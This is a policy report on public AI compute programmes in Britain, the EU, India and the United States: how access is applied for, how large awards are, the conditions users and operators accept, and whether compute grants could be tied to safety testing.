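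The UK government is also testing rented capacity. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in commercial cloud credits, plus help from engineers at a public laboratory. Firms had one week in July to apply. At £3 an hour for an H100, the maximum award would pay for 15 chips running continuously for a year.

### Applying in the EU

EuroHPC has separate routes for companies and for scientists, and the companies' routes are much faster. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a Czech guide for applicants from the National Competence Centre in HPC, describes three routes for companies. One, Playground, gives newcomers 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days. Another, Fast Lane, gives firms that have used supercomputers before up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days. For both, EuroHPC checks only that the applicant is eligible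 and the job is technically feasible, and it takes applications in the order they arrive.

The third route, Large Scale, gives 50,000 to 2.4 million hours for up to a year. Industrial experts compare the proposals twice a month on innovation and impact, and decide within about two weeks. Winners of a grant from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU fund for young technology companies, skip this evaluation and go to the front of the queue, according to the industry group ADR Association (2025).

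All three routes are free for start-ups and small firms that work on AI, while larger companies can pay by the hour, according to LUMI's user information. Applicants do not need to be in the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists more than 40 eligible countries for the older machines, including Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. A British start-up that loses the Gateway lottery can therefore apply for five times as many hours through Fast Lane.

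Scientists wait longer for time on EuroHPC's machines. EuroHPC reviews applications to use AI in science every two months and takes about a month to decide. General research projects wait four months. The very largest projects wait six months but can receive up to 3 million node-hours. A node is a single server, which in EuroHPC's GPU systems usually has four GPUs, so the maximum is about 12 million GPU-hours.

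Companies get faster service but a limited share of the machines. According to ADR Association, industrial innovation can use at most 30% of the EU's computing time. If the EU pays for half of a machine, that is 15% of the machine's total time, and the host country decides who uses the other half of the total. This limit is hard to reconcile with EuroHPC's description of its new machines as primarily for start-ups and small firms, unless EuroHPC raises the ceiling or host countries give companies much of their own share.

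### Applying in India and the United States

India's portal serves start-ups, researchers and public bodies. It approves small requests automatically, so it is about as easy to use as Playground. But a team that wants 20,000 hours waits two to six weeks for the committee's decision, while EuroHPC would answer in four working days.

Developers of large Indian models go through a separate competition. The government received more than 500 proposals and chose four start-ups (Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan) in the first phase, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*.

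In the United States, NAIRR has free tracks for research and teaching, and NSF matches each project to a resource. Teachers apply for resources that a whole class can use. American awards are small on average. If NSF had divided the 1.2 million H100-hours that CSET counted in 2024 equally among its first 350 projects, each would have received about 3,400 hours, a third of a Gateway award. This average understates what the projects got, because many received cloud credits or access to models instead.

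### What an award buys

The largest award in Britain's open call was 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 160 chips continuously for a year, or all of Isambard-AI for less than eleven days. The table shows the same conversion for other awards and compares each with the 47.7 million GPU-hours Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

| Award | Maximum GPU-hours | Period | Chips running nonstop | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly hours |
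|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 | 0.01% |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | 0.02% |
| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 3 months | 23 | 0.1% |
| UK Sovereign AI | 1 million | 1 year (assumed) | 114 | 2.1% |
| UK open call | 1.4 million | 1 year | 160 | 2.9% |
| EU Large Scale | 2.4 million | 1 year | 274 | 5.0% |
| India, Sarvam | 17.9 million | 6 months | 4,096 | 38% |

The hours are not equivalent, because several of the older EuroHPC machines use the A100, the generation before the H100. Even so, the table shows that most users receive only a small share of a large machine. Five chips for three months are enough to adapt an existing language model to a new task or test an algorithm, but not to train a large model from scratch.

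A rule of thumb for estimating the size of model an award can train is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One of Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run job might sustain 40% of that.

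Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations if the model uses all its parameters for every token. That is about 25 million GPU-hours, more than half of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would train a model of about 22 billion parameters on the same data.

Developers can reduce the hours needed with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model uses a tenth of them, it needs about 2.5 million hours, less than two of the largest British awards combined. These figures cover only the final training run, and the experiments before it can use as many hours again.

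### More applicants than hours

Isambard-AI went from half-empty to regularly reaching capacity within a year. Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that more than 350 projects had been running on it in January (Parallel Parliament). By July it had about 850 projects, with 3,800 users, according to *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026), a talk by the staff who run the machine.

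Start-ups alone could use all of the machine's hours. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, 1.4 times what the machine can supply in a year. The average request was about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum, so not all applicants asked for the maximum. The fund responded by doubling the hours for its companies, which leaves fewer for everyone else when the machine is full.

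European firms are just as keen when a call offers more than spare machine time. FFplus, an EU-funded project that helps small firms use supercomputers, reached the 250-proposal limit for a generative AI call in less than 24 hours, according to its Spanish partner, CESGA. Such a cap favours firms that already had a proposal ready, and it hides how many others would have applied.

Larger awards are much harder to win. In its first year NAIRR approved about 350 of more than 600 requests, most of them modest. In a 2024 EU competition for large AI models, 94 teams applied and four won, according to The Next Web (2024). The winners shared €1 million and 8.8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo, an average of 2.2 million hours each. India accepted fewer than 1% of the foundation model proposals it received in the first phase. Governments do not count the time that rejected teams spend on their applications.

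### Who ends up with the hours

Gilham and colleagues report that Isambard-AI began with mostly academic users in the summer of 2025 and added other groups gradually, until the number and variety of projects rose quickly in the spring of 2026. Counting projects overstates the universities' share of the computing, because a start-up with a million hours from Sovereign AI uses as much computing as 100 Gateway projects. If the first six start-ups use their full million hours each, they will take about an eighth of the machine's annual capacity.

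Compute hours are more concentrated in India, where one company, Sarvam, received nearly twice as many as the 237 ordinary projects combined.

The EU has begun to concentrate its hours as well. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open language models for all the official EU languages, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. It was the first AI project to get what EuroHPC calls strategic access. EuroHPC spreads its ordinary awards much more widely. Since the end of 2021 it has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects in all fields of science, an average of about 62,000 each (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*).

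The largest recent award went to one consortium, EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission chose it in June 2026 to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, using up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Wood counted 30,324 GPUs in service and 27,104 on the way in late 2025, and 2.5% of the combined total is about 1,400 chips, or 12.6 million GPU-hours over the year. That is about half of what a 400-billion-parameter model would need on the assumptions above, and many of the chips are slower than Isambard-AI's. EUROPA will therefore have to use a mixture of experts, train on less data or find more computing elsewhere.

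### What users have done with their hours

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* provides the most detailed evidence, describing ten projects. A team at the University of Manchester retrained a European weather model to map British air pollution in two days on a single eight-chip server, or 384 GPU-hours. Another Manchester team, with University College London, used 50,000 GPU-hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models, which beat general-purpose models on financial data. The UK-LLM project, which builds models for Welsh and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU-hours.

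The university chose these projects to celebrate the machine's first year, so they show what is possible rather than typical. Even so, they suggest that hours used are a poor guide to the value of the result, since the pollution model used less than a twentieth of a Gateway award.

One of the ten stories seems to describe more computing than its award would cover. Prima Mente, a start-up that works on dementia, received a million hours from Sovereign AI. The university reports that the company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that would take more than 30 million hours if the model used all its parameters for every token. The model may use only a small share of its parameters for each token, the company may have done much of the training elsewhere, or the token count may be wrong.

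Britain could measure how much public computing contributes to such projects. When UKRI draws lots between applications of similar quality, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing their later publications, products or funding would show what the hours added. The cloud pilot comes closest to this. The government intends to hold a ballot if too many firms apply, and it expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in the surveys and interviews of an outside evaluation. With twenty winners, the pilot could detect only a large effect, but Gateway makes enough awards for a proper study.

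### Many small awards or a few large ones

Supporters of large awards argue that some models only become useful above a certain size, and that a hundred small awards cannot be combined into one large training run. If the result is open, people who never applied for computing can use it too. OpenEuroLLM makes this case for its own models, which other countries and companies can adapt while keeping control of them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a more political reason, saying that EUROPA shows "we can match the best while staying true to our values" (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)).

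This argument depends on the model being good enough for people to choose it over the free alternatives. Private developers can spend far more than 12.6 million hours on a model, and they release new ones every few months. South Korea no longer expects its national contest to produce a frontier model. Officials also have to pick the right team in advance, and the South Korean ministry eliminated the team with the best benchmark score.

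The University of Bristol prefers to spread the hours, and says its plan is "to keep expanding access, not narrow it". UKRI follows the same logic in preferring first-time users at the Gateway stage. Nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, so it makes sense to try many of them with small allocations. EUROPA's 12.6 million hours would be enough for 1,260 Gateway awards, more than the number of projects Isambard-AI supported in its first year.

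Small projects take a lot of staff time to support, however. Isambard-AI has more than 100 users for every member of staff, and many users now let AI agents write and run their jobs. One user created about a billion small files, which reached the storage system's limit on the number of files, so the operators imposed quotas. That user appears to have held an award of hundreds of thousands of hours, so inexperience causes trouble in large projects too. Gilham and colleagues attribute the problem to rapid growth and a change in the users' backgrounds, and are building an AI assistant to answer routine support requests.

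The better objection to small awards is that the state could give applicants money instead. At prices between India's tender rate of about $1.60 an hour and a commercial rate of $4, a Gateway award is worth $16,000 to $40,000, which a research council could give the applicant to spend on any cloud. A grant could not easily replace an award to a team that needs 2,000 connected chips for a month, because clouds prefer to sell blocks of that size to large customers on long contracts. A state-owned supercomputer therefore adds most when it runs jobs that need many chips at once, and when companies have little reason to do the work, as with a Welsh language model or one that hospitals can train on patient records.

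Small awards are still the cheapest way to choose who should get the large ones. UKRI already asks applicants for its biggest awards to show that they have used GPUs before and cannot progress without more of them, so a Gateway project can serve as the first test. But both kinds of project now compete for time on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which is full. If the cloud pilot works, the government could move many small projects to rented chips and keep Isambard-AI for projects that need hundreds of chips together.

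## The conditions users and operators accept today

Researchers and companies that receive computing time on a public machine accept rules about who may use it and for what purpose. The operators of the EU's gigafactories will accept many more. Most of the rules protect public money, private data and the machines themselves, or limit foreign influence. Few concern the dangers of the AI that users build.

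A safety condition is a term of access that requires a user to assess, limit or disclose those dangers. A cybersecurity rule might stop a thief from copying a model, but it would not make the developer check whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The table sorts the main British and EU rules by purpose.

| Purpose | Main condition | Who must comply | Who checks | What happens on failure |
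|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | UK open call: UK-based applicants, within subsidy limits | Applicants | UKRI | No award |
| Lawful use, including copyright | AIRR access agreements | Users | Host universities | Investigation, loss of hours or access |
| Data protection | Gigafactories: operational data stays in the EU | Operators | EuroHPC | Rejected bid |
| Cybersecurity | Gigafactories: certified security management | Operators | EuroHPC | Rejected bid if the score is too low |
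| National control | Gigafactories: EU-controlled leadership, screening of all users | Operators | EuroHPC and a body of public funders | Rejected bid, or refusal of a foreign customer |
| Model safety | EU AI Act: tests and incident reports for the largest models | Model developers | European Commission | Fines |

### Britain: binding agreements without routine checks

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, described the AIRR's rules in an April 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. All users enter into access agreements with the host university and the funder, UKRI. They must obey UK law, including copyright law, so they need a licence to train a model on protected works unless a legal exception applies. If there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach, the university can investigate, suspend or end access, withdraw hours, and use the remedies in the contract.

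A fellow peer had asked her what monitoring or audits would catch infringement, and she listed penalties but no routine checks. Enforcement therefore depends on someone raising a suspicion. Usage logs record how many chips a job used and for how long, but not whether the user had a licence for the text. Isambard-AI's staff is too small to inspect every dataset.

Open-call applicants accept UKRI's terms by logging in to the portal and using the machine. The UK government can pause a project's access to free the chips for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements". It promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. This lets the state use its own machine in an emergency, but it can disrupt teams that planned their work around a fixed award.

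The open call also has something close to a safety condition. One of its four scored criteria covers ethical or responsible research, including how the team will manage the issues it identifies. A biology team that ignored the possible misuse of its model could lose marks and miss out on an award.

The criterion is a weak safeguard. Rival applicants score it and may know little about misuse. They judge a plan before the work has started, and the guidance does not require the team to test the finished model or publish what it finds. The form has a separate section on "trusted research and innovation", the British term for guarding research against theft and hostile foreign use, but assessors do not score it.

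### AI Factories: a report at the end

EuroHPC JU generally expects users of the EU's AI Factories to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a report when their computing time runs out. EuroHPC can use these reports to see what the computing time produced. Its general guidance does not require users to report on the risks of their models.

The programme's descriptions mention ethics. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* says the route for scientists has "an emphasis on ethical AI", and a call by EuroHPC JU (2025) aims to support "ethical artificial intelligence". This aim may influence which projects reviewers choose, but it gives EuroHPC nothing specific to enforce. It has even less effect on the fast routes for companies, where EuroHPC checks only that the firm is eligible and the job will run.

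EuroHPC is stricter with the centres that host the machines. Each new host signs a model agreement, and EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the Commission and the participating countries, must approve any deviation from it in advance (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

### Gigafactories: who controls the site

Gigafactory operators face the most detailed rules in any of these programmes. The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which requires each consortium to have a coordinator with its headquarters and controlling owners in the EU.

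The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's tender defines control to include a majority of the shares, a veto or seats on the board, and commercial or financial links that give decisive influence. A European company could therefore fail the control test if it depended heavily enough on one American lender or customer.

Qualified staff must also run the critical systems from inside the EU, and the operator may not subcontract core technical work or data processing to companies established outside it. The operator must keep its data out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies, in practice as well as in law. Within four years of opening, the operator is expected to run the site on software that Europeans control.

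The operator must also screen everyone who asks for access. The June 2026 slides in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), marked non-binding, limited use to "like-minded countries". The tender describes a global user base and puts more weight on screening. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the regulation applies the same eligibility conditions to non-EU users as to consortium members.

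Each site will have a Public Governance Body, made up of representatives of the Commission and of the countries that pay for it. The operator needs its approval in advance for three things:

- access agreements with foreign entities that might raise concerns about the EU's security, interests or autonomy
- major changes in ownership, control or finances, such as moving critical assets out of the EU
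- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

In a joint letter of March 2026, KI Bundesverband and other European AI associations had asked for more than the tender requires. They proposed that every allocation to a non-EU entity should need prior approval, given only where it clearly served European interests. Under the tender, the operator does the first screening, so the governance body can refuse a sensitive customer only after the operator has recognised it as one. An operator with idle chips has a financial reason to find few problems. The governance body can limit this by monitoring the types of users and the operator's screening methods, but it can only "suggest" further screening measures.

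The screening mainly checks who the users are and which foreign states might influence them, so a European start-up that trained a dangerous model would probably pass. The tender's rules for "dual-use" work, meaning work with both civilian and military applications, require stronger physical security and cybersecurity. These measures protect the work from outsiders but do little to prevent it from harming people.

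### The exemption for large customers

EuroHPC lets a hyperscaler that rents part of a gigafactory as an anchor customer keep "operational autonomy" over its capacity and the services it sells. It also exempts those services from the rules on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI service from an American cloud company that rents chips in a gigafactory. The gigafactory is in the EU and a European company runs it, but the tender's protection against foreign access does not cover the hospital's data. The hospital has to rely on its contract with the cloud company and on EU data protection law. If the hospital bought from the gigafactory's operator instead, the tender's stricter rules would apply to its data.

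EuroHPC made the exemption to attract large customers, because the sites need the income. Screening still applies to the whole facility "without exception", including a hyperscaler's customers. This may be hard to carry out, because the operator is responsible for the screening, but the hyperscaler knows who its customers are and may be reluctant to share their names. The tender leaves each bidder to propose a method, so the quality of the screening will depend partly on contracts between the operator and its largest tenant.

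A single gigafactory will therefore work under several sets of access rules. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for the computing hours the EU buys, and may write special rules for strategic or security-related projects. EuroHPC JU leaves each member state to manage its own share. The operator sets terms for its commercial customers, and a hyperscaler sets terms for its own customers.

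Public reporting covers only part of the site's use. By 31 January each year, the operator must give the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the EU's hours. The regulation sets no equivalent duty for commercial hours, which will make up most of the site's capacity.

In its guidance before the tender, EuroHPC warned that a consortium that failed to complete the agreed project would probably face penalties or lose its contract. These terms do not bind any operator yet because bidding is still open.

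### What the gigafactory tender rewards

EuroHPC scores bids out of 100, with half the points for a technical, strategic and financial assessment, a quarter for size and services, and a quarter for price. The table shows how many points each main criterion is worth.

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Price, adjusted for chip performance | 25 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 |
| Number of H100-equivalents | 12.5 |
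| Ready-made AI services, including safety tools | 6.25 |
| Added value for the EU, including sovereignty | 6 |
| Quality of service, cybersecurity and user screening | 3 |
| Energy efficiency and sustainability | 2 |

Safety appears in the fourth row, as part of the ready-made services. These include hosted models and what EuroHPC calls trust services: guardrails that block harmful output, tools for checking safety compliance, and audits against the AI Act. The tender does not divide the 6.25 points between hosted models and trust services. If trust services received half, they would be worth about three points, while a medium site can gain five by doubling its first phase from 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents.

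Operators earn these points for offering safety tools, which customers can decline. The award criteria give operators no credit for requiring users to test their models. The tools could still help a town council or small firm that wants to use AI responsibly but has no specialists. They are less likely to restrain a developer who is careless or in a hurry.

The tender also uses "trustworthiness" to cover encryption, certified information security and separate environments for sensitive work, which have little to do with how models behave. EuroHPC rejects any bid that scores below 9 out of 15 on service quality, which includes security, but it sets no such minimum for safety tools alone.

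### India and the United States

The conditions India is known to set, such as the eligibility checks and the review of larger projects, mostly protect the subsidy. The developers of the national models accept more obligations. Sarvam, for instance, had to build an open model. Its contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also requires safety tests.

When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it allotted ₹20.46 crore (about $2 million) to "Safe and Trusted AI", or 0.2% of the mission's budget. Sarvam's computing bill alone was twelve times the "Safe and Trusted AI" allotment. The money is for research projects, Indian-made tools and guidelines, and self-assessment checklists for developers. This work could produce useful methods, but it does not make a safety test a condition of using the portal.

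In the United States, NAIRR has no single owner to set the terms, so each project follows the rules of whichever agency, university or company supplies its resource. The clearest case of a special condition is the secure branch, which is meant to protect the privacy of medical records and other sensitive data.

Donors set some of the tightest limits on dangerous use. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use of their models to develop weapons, and their general policies are a natural starting point for the terms of the access they donate. But these policies cover what researchers do with the company's models and do not require them to test new models they train on a donated cluster.

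President Biden's October 2023 order creating the pilot also required companies to tell the government the results of their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NAIRR's users were far below that level. CSET estimates that all the computing NSF granted in 2024 came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The reporting rule ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

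### Where the law requires tests

The main counter-example to this pattern is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to developers who put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing a systemic risk.

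The gigafactory tender requires compliance with the Act, but these developers would have a duty to test anyway. The clause adds a contractual duty on the operator to run the facility lawfully.

Few users of today's public machines will reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for one of Isambard-AI's chips, that many operations take about 6.9 million GPU-hours. The largest ordinary EU award, 2.4 million hours, is about a third of that. The EUROPA consortium could cross the threshold if it used its 12.6 million hours on one training run, though a mixture-of-experts design could keep its model well below it.

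The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A university that trains a model on an AI Factory and keeps it in the laboratory could therefore have no duty under the Act to test it. That is sensible for most projects. For example, a team that adapts a small translation model has little to test for.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poorer guide to danger in biology, where a small specialised model could be hazardous. Biden's order therefore set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Reaching that threshold takes about 69,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Britain's open call offers up to 1.4 million GPU-hours and names engineering biology as a priority, but its guidance sets no threshold above which a team must report test results. It relies instead on the scored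 answer about responsible research.

The EU's one condition on the models themselves is openness. Under the gigafactory regulation, EuroHPC can give free compute hours to European projects that build "open-frontier" models, which the developers must make widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Openness lets outside researchers look for faults. It also makes testing before release more important, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

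The AI Act's testing duties will matter more once the gigafactories open. A medium site at its minimum first-phase size could perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days if it devoted every chip to one model. Commercial customers are the most likely to attempt such a run, because public users have no firm right to that much computing time.

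## Could public compute be used to require safety measures?

A government that gives away computing time could make safety tests a condition of getting it. It already decides who receives the time, and it can refuse applicants without a new law. But the condition would bind only developers who need the state's chips. The companies that build the most capable AI models don't need them. Some national projects do, and access is valuable enough to them to justify the cost of serious testing.

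### Why computing is easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object, and its owner can refuse to let someone use it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in buildings with large power supplies, which outsiders can detect. Chips are also easy to count, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Very few firms make advanced chips. In early 2024 NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips.

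Governments could use these properties to see who is building large models, steer chips towards work they favour, and withhold chips from developers who break safety rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that access to large-scale computing should depend on following rules agreed by democratic countries, with hardware mechanisms to check compliance.

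Monitoring public compute is a much smaller step, because the state has to watch only the chips it pays for. Record-keeping is easier too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log the GPU-hours and purpose of every job, so that auditors could verify a slowdown in AI development. They accept that companies could cheat a basic version, but estimate that extra safeguards would limit the error to about 6%. On a public machine like Isambard-AI in Bristol, the operator keeps the log, so the developer has less opportunity to falsify it.

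A usage log shows how much computing a job used but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues warn that small specialised models can be hazardous, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. They still want oversight of subsidised compute. They expect nearly all academic and non-profit users to do useful work with it, but point out that poorly supervised grants in other fields have paid for unjustifiably risky research.

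The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has come closest to recommending a safety condition for the use of public compute. Its report *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It suggests that users could have to publish their findings, share their models and carry out safety tests, which regulators and standards bodies would help design. The main aim is to stop private firms from capturing the benefits of public spending. The report also warns that strict terms could deter valuable research and describes the available mechanisms as "underdeveloped".

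### When a developer would accept the terms

Suppose a public programme offers a developer H hours of computing, and each hour saves it an amount s compared with the best alternative elsewhere. Meeting the safety terms costs C, which includes staff, extra computing and any delay. The developer gains by signing if

H × s > C

If an equally good alternative is available at the same price, s is zero and the developer has no reason to accept any burden. Signing does not guarantee compliance, because a developer that has signed can still save C by skipping the tests. It loses the hours only if someone notices and acts. If the developer puts the chance of that at q, complying pays only if

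q × H × s > C

The Indian start-up Sarvam AI received about 17.9 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. The government paid 40% of the price, which saved Sarvam about ₹55 an hour, or about ₹98 crore ($10 million) in total. That total matches the subsidy that Outlook Business reported.

Testing the model would probably have cost much less. If Sarvam had employed ten specialists for a year at ₹1.4 crore each (about $150,000) and used 2% of its compute hours for tests, testing would have cost about ₹19 crore, or a fifth of the subsidy. On these assumptions, Sarvam would have signed, and it would have carried out the tests if it thought skipping them carried at least a one-in-five chance of losing the whole subsidy.

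Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the tests. Investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion in 2026, so a delay that reduced its value by 1% would cost $15 million, more than the entire subsidy. Developers will therefore resist a rule that delays release for months much more than one that lets them test during training.

The saving also depends on what Sarvam would have paid elsewhere. A price list from India's Press Information Bureau shows a lowest bid of ₹139 an hour for an H100 and a market price of ₹400.50. Sarvam itself paid about ₹82 an hour per chip, so it saved nearly ₹320 an hour against that market price, or about ₹570 crore in total. But the same list gives a market price of ₹10,265 an hour for a server with eight H100s, which is more than three times as much per chip. Its market prices are therefore a poor guide to what a customer renting 4,096 chips would pay.

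India's bargaining power over Sarvam has since shrunk. The company raised $345 million in 2026, according to Das's *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (2026), about 13 times its full computing bill. In November, critics objected when it began offering Chinese models after receiving public support. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam said it ran its commercial platform on chips bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). A company with its own chips can move work to them if the conditions on public compute become inconvenient.

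The threat of withdrawal also weakens as the project proceeds. If the state pays evenly over six months, a developer with a ₹98 crore subsidy has only about ₹16 crore left to lose after five months, which is less than the estimated cost of the tests, and nothing after its last hour of compute. Sarvam also promised to release its models under open licences, as TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reported, so the state could not recall them if a test later found a serious fault.

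### How public machines compare with company fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing, owned or rented, five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares the central estimates with public programmes.

| Developer or programme | H100-equivalents | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | In use, December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | In use, December 2025 |
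| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | In use, December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | In use, December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | In use, December 2025 |
| EU gigafactories at full scale | At least 600,000 | Tender open; most of the money not committed |
| EU gigafactories, phase 1 | At least 220,000 | Tender open |
| South Korea's first bulk purchase | About 45,000, if all are B200s | In service, October 2026 |
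| India's portal | About 38,000 chips, not converted | Onboarded, March 2026 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Installed |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | Installed |

The company figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, used about as much computing at the end of 2025 as the EU wants from all seven gigafactories at full scale. The four public programmes at the bottom of the table add up to roughly 113,000, less than 2% of the five companies' total, including Indian chips that nobody was using.

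The gap grew in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Sarvam's subsidy in a little over two hours.

A developer that rejects public terms can also seek compute from the rest of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equal to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five leading developers were not using roughly 10 million of them. Most of these chips already have users, and Canadian start-ups complain that they can't find any to rent, but a company with enough money can outbid others.

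### Who would have reason to comply

Public compute gives governments almost no leverage over frontier companies. Giving Anthropic the whole of Britain's Isambard-AI free for a year would add less than 0.5% to the computing the company used in 2025. Larger sites do not solve the problem, because a gigafactory operator needs big customers to pay for the building, and a frontier company could demand easier terms in return for becoming a tenant. The planned American machine Solstice would be big enough to matter, but private partners will probably pay for most of it, so the US government's leverage would have to come from the land, power and permits it contributes.

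Governments have much more influence over the national developers they support. The EUROPA consortium's 12.6 million hours would cost $20–50 million at prices from $1.60 to $4 an hour. South Korea values six months of support for each remaining team in its national contest at 40 billion won, about $29 million. India has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). These developers also want official backing, which they cannot get from commercial clouds. A safety condition would probably change their behaviour if ministers were prepared to enforce it.

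Whether start-ups could afford safety testing depends on the size of the award. Applicants to Britain's Sovereign AI fund asked for an average of 335,000 hours, worth about $0.5–1.3 million. With awards that size, they could afford a modest test. India's 237 ordinary projects averaged about 39,000 hours. At ₹55 an hour, the average subsidy is about $23,000, which would pay one of the specialists in the Sarvam example for less than two months.

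Academics have less money for computing, but many can use other machines. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis found that national facilities provide just under a third of the advanced computing British academics use, and that almost half of all users rely on local or private clusters. A researcher who faced weeks of paperwork for a 10,000-hour award might stay on the department's own machine. A short form would be a small burden and would reach the few academic projects that deserve a closer look. For anything stricter, the government would have to deal with the university as a whole, which has far more to lose than one researcher.

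### The biosafety precedent

American biologists have worked under funding conditions of this kind for half a century. In 1976, a year after scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for experiments with it. NIH is the main federal funder of health research and enforces the guidelines through its grants. An institution that accepts NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the guidelines in all such work, including projects funded by companies or charities.

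Each institution sets up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside. The committee reviews riskier experiments before they begin, but the guidelines exempt many routine ones. Institutions must report serious accidents. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for the project and for the institution's other work of this kind. NIH penalised the haematologist Martin Cline, who lost federal grant money after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval.

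Public compute programmes could copy the rule that makes the whole institution responsible. The 43 British universities in the AIRR evaluation had 414 projects, an average of nearly ten each. A Gateway award is worth $16,000–40,000, but a university that could lose ten of them, plus a few larger awards, would have good reason to check on a careless team. The university would also know its researchers much better than Isambard-AI's staff do.

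The comparison has limits, because AI developers have no standard as settled as biologists' physical containment levels, which specify the doors, cabinets and clothing a laboratory needs. A researcher can also copy a trained model from a public machine and modify it elsewhere, whereas a dangerous microbe has to stay in a suitable laboratory. The NIH guidelines also left out private companies that took no NIH money. Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed that gap in 1977 with an ordinance that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city. Governments would need a law to close the same gap with frontier AI companies.

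### Law, procurement and export controls

A law such as the EU's AI Act can bind a developer that wants nothing from the state. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

California's SB 53 contains both a plan for a public compute cluster, CalCompute, and rules for frontier developers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes an early version of the bill, which had only two provisions, one of them CalCompute. The final law also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, whether or not they use CalCompute. That was sensible, because those companies could have avoided any conditions tied to the cluster by not using it.

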